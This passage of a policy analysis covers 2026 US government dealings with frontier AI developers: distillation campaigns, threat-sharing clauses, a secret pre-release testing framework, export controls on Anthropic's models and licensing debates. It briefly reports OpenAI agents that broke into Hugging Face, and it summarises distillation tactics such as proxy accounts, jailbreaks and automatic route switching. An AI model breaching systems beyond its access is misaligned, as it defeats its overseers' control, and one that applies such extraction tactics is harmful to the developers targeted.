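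Some in the industry doubted that a new body was necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using the centres that companies already belong to. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is reasonable. Companies share embarrassing information only with people they trust, and a new centre would have to earn that trust from scratch. Existing centres are less obviously suited to a problem that affects only a handful of frontier developers, like the one that led to the main warning of 2026.

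### A warning about copied models

In distillation, engineers train one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. In a distillation attack, a competitor does it with someone else's model without permission, by collecting answers in bulk. The competitor opens accounts and asks questions as a customer would, so it doesn't have to break into the developer's network or access the model's weights.

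The developer usually sees the evidence first. In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Each account averaged roughly 670 messages, few enough to pass for a busy customer.

The government responded publicly on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the allegation that foreign entities, mainly in China, were extracting the abilities of American frontier models through coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks. Kratsios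 warned that the copies could look comparable to the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, though he did not claim they were as good. He also warned that the copiers could strip out security measures.

In the memorandum, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promises to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". It also promises to help companies coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices, and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

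This is more specific than anything about warnings in the published text of NSM-25, because it says who would receive the information and what it would contain. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the White House adviser's memorandum the first major American response to the companies' complaints. The memorandum was a policy statement and had no binding force. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, asked the White House for details of its work with companies and got no answer.

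Almost at once, on 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about the alleged copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

The detailed public warning took until September. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies named the three companies that Anthropic had accused and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 model CAISI had tested that summer. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also described the methods:

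- The companies sent requests directly to developers, through cloud providers, and through resellers that automatically hide information about the user.
- They used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographical restrictions.
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers.
- When a developer blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another.
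- They checked the quality of the answers for signs that the developer had taken countermeasures.

A developer's security team could use this, for example, to look for an account that goes quiet just as a similar pattern of questions starts arriving through a reseller. The agencies also say in the advisory that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their activity over several providers so that no single one would detect it. No developer can solve this problem alone, because Anthropic, for example, can see what happens to Claude but not what the same customer is asking GPT or Gemini. An agency that hears from all the developers can combine their reports.

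The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. An intelligence service is much better placed than a company to reach that conclusion. The advisory's summary doesn't explain how the agencies reached it, which is normal when the evidence comes from secret sources.

The agencies marked the advisory "clear", so even the smallest start-up could read it. The six companies it names could also read it and change their methods. That risk was probably acceptable in this case, because developers had already publicly accused some of the companies and much of the evidence was in the developers' own records.

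A warning about espionage would be harder to publish. If the FBI learned from an informant that a foreign intelligence service had recruited an engineer at a frontier developer, a public advisory would alert the engineer and might expose the informant. The developer would need a quick, private warning from someone allowed to give it. The agencies' detailed public warning about the distillation campaign therefore doesn't show that they also have a reliable private channel.

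### The partnerships in NSPM-11

Clause 4(c) of NSPM-11 comes closest to ordering the creation of a channel for passing threat information to developers. Under the White House text, four bodies "shall develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI technologies, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The commitments in the two October 2024 documents were different.

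| | NSM-25, clause 3.2(a) | 2024 fact sheet | NSPM-11, clause 4(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Give "appropriate Government assistance", as a policy goal | Give timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information | Develop partnerships, which "may include sharing threat intelligence" |
| Agencies | None named | None named | Defense, Energy, ODNI and the NSA |
| Recipients | Relevant non-government entities | AI developers | Willing private-sector companies |
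| Deadline | None | None | 3 October 2026 |

Trump named the responsible agencies and set them a deadline, which Biden's published text did not do. However, clause 4(c) is weaker than the 2024 fact sheet on threat warnings. Agencies must develop partnerships, but the word "may" lets them decide what those partnerships include. The NSA could meet the deadline by running joint red-team exercises with one company, without ever warning it about foreign hackers.

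Agencies may also help companies vet their staff, protect their data centres and carry out security research that the companies could not do alone. They may provide technical support like that given to defence contractors. Vetting helps guard against theft by insiders, which NSM-25 listed as a threat, but the memorandum's public text did not offer help with it.

Neither CISA nor the FBI has a role in clause 4(c), although Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the FBI's director and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Both agencies helped write the distillation advisory, and a company worried about a spy on its staff would normally turn to the FBI. The clause directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable" but doesn't put any of them in charge, so a developer with several agency partners could still not know which one to call about a security problem.

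Clause 4(e) directs ODNI to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. Biden's fact sheet had described a different priority, foreign operations against the American AI industry. ODNI could satisfy clause 4(e) by studying a new Chinese model without looking into how its makers obtained the training data. The clause provides for sharing the findings with allies but doesn't mention companies.

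Developers had asked for a more dependable arrangement. In March 2025, while the White House was collecting proposals for the Action Plan, Anthropic recommended classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, along with faster security clearances for industry staff. OpenAI's proposed "front door" at the Commerce Department also included classified threat intelligence. Clause 4(c) allows agencies to provide most of what the companies asked for but doesn't require it. The clause also offers help with vetting, but vetting isn't a clearance, so a developer's security chief could get an agency's help spotting a suspicious job applicant and still be unable to read a secret report.

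The Council on Foreign Relations explains the partnerships as a form of leverage. In this view, the government can't build frontier models itself, so it tries to influence the companies that can by offering them contracts, joint security research and threat intelligence. This would help explain why Trump made intelligence sharing optional, since an agency gains little leverage from intelligence it has to give everyone. But leverage is a worrying basis for a warning system, because the company under attack may be the one with the worst relations with the government.

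Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met the 3 October deadline. The NSA's conversations with frontier model companies that summer may have been about testing. The September advisory covers the threat mentioned in clause 4(c), but publishing a warning for everyone is different from forming a partnership. Several partnerships could have been in place by the deadline without any public sign, because the clause doesn't require agencies to announce their partners and a company with foreign customers may prefer not to advertise its work with an intelligence agency.

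Clause 3(d) says only that a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" will be issued within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It doesn't say who will write the annex or whether the annex will cover threats to developers, and it doesn't require the White House to announce that the annex is finished.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to set up a system for sharing information about software flaws. Section 2(d) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Participation was voluntary for AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

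Advanced models had become good enough at finding software flaws to create a coordination problem. If models from three companies scan the same widely used program and each reports the same 50 suspected flaws, the volunteers who maintain the program receive 150 reports, some of them mistaken, and can't tell which to deal with first. Under the order, the clearinghouse would divide up the scanning to avoid duplication, confirm which flaws are real, then decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches.

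The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the order gives few details, and suggested that clearinghouse participants might use AI tools to search infrastructure systems for flaws. The order also doesn't specify who would hold the list of unfixed flaws. That list would be valuable to hackers, and the NSA, one of the agencies involved, has its own uses for secret flaws.

AI developers would mainly contribute to the clearinghouse, by lending their models or reporting what the models find. They would also benefit from it, because they run the same operating systems and open-source software as everyone else, and a patch might fix a flaw that a spy intended to use. But a developer couldn't learn from a list of software flaws that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it.

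The opening section of the June 2026 executive order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of the tasks that follow requires an agency to warn a developer. Section 3(a) provides for sharing some classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", but these concern what the developers' own models can do.

### What slows the flow

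Secrecy is the oldest obstacle, and neither of Trump's June orders changes the rules on who may see classified information. Clause 4(c) might help indirectly. An agency may sponsor a company's clearance for certain kinds of agreement, and a partnership under the clause could perhaps count as one. If agencies accept that argument, a developer that sells nothing secret to the government could then qualify for a clearance.

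Companies' legal concerns may hinder information sharing as much as agencies' secrecy rules do. The distillation warning depended on what developers had seen, and a company that shares information about an attack may worry about lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove that worry. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act gives companies liability protections, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the Act also exempts the information from public-records requests and lets companies share it without giving up legal privilege. The Act also directs agencies to have procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with cleared companies and declassified ones more widely.

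As of early December 2026, the Act is in force only until 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with lapses in between. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House had put a ten-year extension into its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate had not. On 1 November, 35 business groups wrote to the negotiators asking for the House version. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster too.

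The opposition comes mainly from Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He says he will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute concerns past work by CISA, an agency that shares its initials with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. Trump's cyber officials want Congress to extend the Act without conditions.

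If the Act expires, agencies can still warn developers, but developers will have less protection when they report an attack. The year of short extensions seems to have had a modest effect so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in that time. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That could affect AI developers, many of which are young companies without an established habit of sharing.

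Daniel also wanted Congress to add distillation attacks to the Act explicitly, which renewal alone wouldn't do. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share. But lawmakers wrote the Act with hacking in mind, and a company that distils a model may just be a customer breaking the terms of use, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to call its account details a "cyber threat indicator".

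This uncertainty already limits what developers tell each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done some coordination through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that they shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust rules allowed. The article argues that exchanging narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably be lawful. But lawyers would have to assess each case, which is a serious drawback when the attackers' software can switch providers automatically. The author's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014, which Congress turned into law in the 2015 Act.

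A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a voluntary, confidential way for developers to report distillation to the government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026. Formally, information would pass only from companies to agencies, though Just Security assumes it would flow both ways in practice. The bill would also make the executive branch assess what help it is giving the owners of copied models and report to Congress, which might reveal more about the private channel than clause 4(c) will.

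Daniel said that because of cuts in staff and funding, CISA had been sending out fewer alerts and NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogues.

### A developer in dispute with the government

Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration makes it unclear whether an agency would still warn a company that the president has told it to avoid. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had scrapped a $200 million deal with Anthropic and that the two were still in a legal dispute in late April 2026.

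Anthropic supported the government's work on distillation despite the dispute. When Kratsios published his memorandum, Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, called it "an important move" and looked forward to "continuing to collaborate". That week Trump said Anthropic officials had been to the White House and that the company was "shaping up". The agencies did not leave Anthropic out, at least in public. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI listed Claude among the models that Chinese companies had copied.

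Clause 3(b) of NSPM-11 could make a dispute with the government more serious. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off, weaken or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. The clause also covers subcontractors. It names no company, but Trump signed the memorandum three months after his order against Anthropic, and the clause could apply to a similar dispute.

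Agencies may grant waivers for up to a year when a relationship is necessary for national security, and the clause lists "threat intelligence sharing" as a possible reason. The phrase could cover an agency warning a developer or a developer telling an agency how foreign hackers are using its model. The second seems at least as likely, because a waiver depends on whether the government needs the relationship. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days.

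Clause 3(b) applies only to contracts, so an agency doesn't need a waiver to warn a company. The FBI could still telephone a developer that had lost all its government work. The indirect effects are more worrying. A company that loses its last classified contract may also lose the basis for its clearance, and its staff could then no longer receive the most detailed warnings. Officials might also hesitate to help a company that the president has attacked, even though a foreign state would gain just as much from stealing its model. A waiver could preserve the contract and the clearance, but an agency head would have to approve it and justify the decision to the White House. The clause doesn't say whether a waiver can be renewed after a year.

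## What do developers now give the government, and who receives it?

Developers of the most capable closed models, whose weights they do not release, can now give the government early access to those models under a voluntary framework. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 and has refused to publish it. Developers have also sent the White House lists of customers, from which the government chooses a model's other early users. In return, the government tells developers which customers it has cleared and, where agencies think it appropriate, how a model did on secret tests of its hacking ability. The order behind the framework gives CAISI no role, though the centre still tests models under its own agreements.

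### The steps in the order

Section 3 of Trump's June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the framework. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. NIST's small role was a late addition. A May draft had left Commerce out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

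The process starts with a classified benchmark. The agencies test models for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the level is secret, a company can't tell from public documents whether its next model will reach it.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. Mingyan Liu objects that one official both writes the standard and judges models against it. This objection assumes the phrase means both, which seems the most natural reading.

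A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. For example, a company that plans to give a group of banks access on 31 October could give the government access on 1 October, and the public might not get the model until late November. The May draft allowed 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry wanted 14. Companies had argued that the longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a summary for universities.

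The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is defensive. A bank or water company that gets a powerful model before hackers do can use it to find and fix weak points in its own systems.

The order also calls for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including how agencies may use the model and what they may disclose. These terms protect the developer from its testers, since an official who copied the weights or described an unreleased model to a competitor could do as much damage as a spy. The terms on use also matter because a model very good at finding software flaws would help the NSA spy on foreign networks. Only the participants have seen the terms that determine whether the agency may use a borrowed model for its own operations.

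Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing new models.

Biden's design in NSM-25 was also voluntary, but different agencies received the models and they looked for more kinds of danger.

| | NSM-25 (2024) | June 2026 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in charge | AI Safety Institute for most unclassified tests; NSA and Energy for classified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
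| Part for Commerce | Leads unclassified testing and is the developers' main contact | Consulted, through NIST |
| Dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, and models acting on their own | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Which models | No fixed threshold | Those above a classified threshold |
| What the developer hears | Findings and suggested remedies | Assessments "as appropriate" |
| Early access for other companies | Not covered | Trusted partners, chosen jointly |

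The narrower list of dangers is a loss if the framework is a company's only contact with government testers. A model could be mediocre at hacking and still give useful advice on growing a pathogen, and section 3 doesn't require anyone to check for that. CAISI's agreements with five developers partly fill that gap.

The vaguer promise about feedback also matters. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic published descriptions in September 2025 of security improvements they had made because of CAISI's tests. They could do this because CAISI had told them what was wrong and let them discuss it publicly. A classified assessment may be just as useful to a developer with staff who hold security clearances, but outsiders will rarely learn of any changes it led to.

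### A framework few people have seen

The administration said on 3 August that it had met its deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said the government was now talking to "many more" companies. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers had expected to read the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

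The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings.

According to an account reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" sounds broader than the hacking ability mentioned in the order and could bring biological dangers back in, though it may just be loose drafting. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several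 parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency runs it. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to retrain the model if testers find a serious problem. A company that has already announced a release date will probably prefer to add a filter instead of retraining.

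Employees' access is also limited during the review. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's staff would have to restrict their use of the model, which would be a large concession. Companies use unreleased models heavily in their own work, and the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July were running partly on one. A limit on internal use would address a danger that testing before public release misses.

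The framework leaves out open-weight models. Agencies can still test such a model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to advise against releasing it. Some American companies that release open-weight models also fear that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that look government-approved. By 5 August, officials were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

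Secrecy may also reduce the number of models the government sees. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry said companies that missed the briefing might decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear whether any foreign governments could become trusted partners.

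### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It also asked who took part, on what terms and under what law. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group says it wants only the procedures, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

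On 9 September, a coalition also asked Trump in a letter to publish the White House AI framework, while accepting that there might be good reasons to withhold some passages (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The science office responded within two weeks of the lawsuit with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The pages show practically nothing about what companies submit or what the government tells them in return.

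In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request as part of an agreement with the government. The Office of the National Cyber Director refused the request in a letter dated 30 October, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

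The refusal turned out to be more informative than the release, because it came with an index of what the government was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's account of the letter and index, the records are:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework;
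- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in total, sent between 25 June and 17 September and naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before release.

The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes, so developers had submitted more than their models. The index shows that the lists went to the national cyber director's office in the White House. The order mentions that office only as one to consult. The messages back to developers were emails, except for one letter from the Commerce Department.

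The first message went out more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing individual customers before the rules for doing so were complete. They were still clearing customers in mid-September. The index describes the partners as "cleared", whereas the order has developers and the government select them together. The government may only be confirming the developers' choices, but a company that has to wait for an email before it can admit a customer has given up some control over its own product.

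Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a list of customers is commercially valuable and could show hackers which banks have an unreleased model on their networks. The case for hiding the framework is weaker. The government relied partly on FOIA's first exemption, which covers properly classified information, although its own official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the government may have classified the framework after someone requested it, which is sometimes allowed.

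It also cited an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a separate request and anticipated this. Hammond told The Daily Signal that the agencies have no executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Hammond's argument is strong for a framework that the government has finished and shown to companies, but much weaker for a draft order containing lawyers' comments. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

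### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Two episodes in June 2026 raised doubts about whether a developer could really refuse. Both happened before the framework existed.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. The bureau used its power over exports, which exists to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and everyone in the world lost access as a result.

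The Brennan Center described the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. American customers presumably lost access too because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign customers in 90 minutes. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the bureau has controlled exports of encryption software for decades, but Protect Democracy says the bureau had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

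Mythos 5 became available again first, to a small set of trusted partners chosen by government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and they were fully available again on 1 July.

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, which it had identified to officials. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but it told the government about the model beforehand, and the government asked it to start with a limited release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, introduced the change as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

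Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI agreed to a request, as a voluntary system is supposed to work. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, though its competitor's experience may have made a threat unnecessary.

### Is this licensing?

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and had made the argument there in August. Conner argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, though no single step amounts to licensing. The export controls on Anthropic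 add pressure to every later request. Congress has not explicitly authorized any of this, and a company that objects has no published rule to cite.

Critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, noted that its author had predicted an involuntary preapproval system as soon as Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden.

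The administration bases its account on the text, which makes participation voluntary and, in section 3(c), rules out a licensing requirement. The major developers have also agreed to the terms. The framework doesn't cover open models, an omission that would be odd in a licensing system. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads section 3(c) as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. It also describes the secret benchmark as groundwork that a mandatory system would need.

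Section 3(c) protects developers less than it appears to. Under it, section 3 creates no licensing power, but agencies keep the powers they already have, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order. A developer that declines to join the framework breaks no rule and remains as exposed to export controls as before.

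The courts are a possible check. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute authorizing them, and that judges would quickly stop any attempt. That may well be right, but a company would have to be willing to sue. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days. Most lawsuits take longer than that, and a developer losing customers to its competitors will usually negotiate rather than wait. A request that the company has agreed to is even harder to challenge.

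Conner's description fits the weeks in June and July 2026 when the two leading developers could not release their best models widely until officials were satisfied. It is less clear whether it fits the framework that followed. The messages about trusted partners show that the government was still clearing early users in September, but that is not the same as approving a public release. Publishing the seven-page document would settle much of the argument.

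Conner does not object to the government having such a power, and thinks the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. Conner proposes a law that would allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Without such limits, Conner argues, an administration could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, and outsiders could not show it because the list of partners is secret.

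### Who might receive it next

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Under NSM-25 the Director's office worked on foreign threats and had no part in testing developers' models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that by late October the task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. It is not yet clear whether developers will send it models or documents. The proposal in the article's title, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to tell the government how much they use AI to build new AI, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

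Members of Congress want to move the centre of this system back to a civilian department. By 4 December they had put forward three major proposals, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer would have to hand over or put up with:

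- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is licensing by any definition.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Trahan had objected to the secret framework in August, telling Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". With a Commerce regulator, developers would know who receives their information, and the public would have someone to hold responsible. Like the AI Safety Institute, the regulator would still depend on the NSA for the most worrying tests of hacking ability. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, developers would deal mainly with the current mix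 of offices until the second half of 2028.
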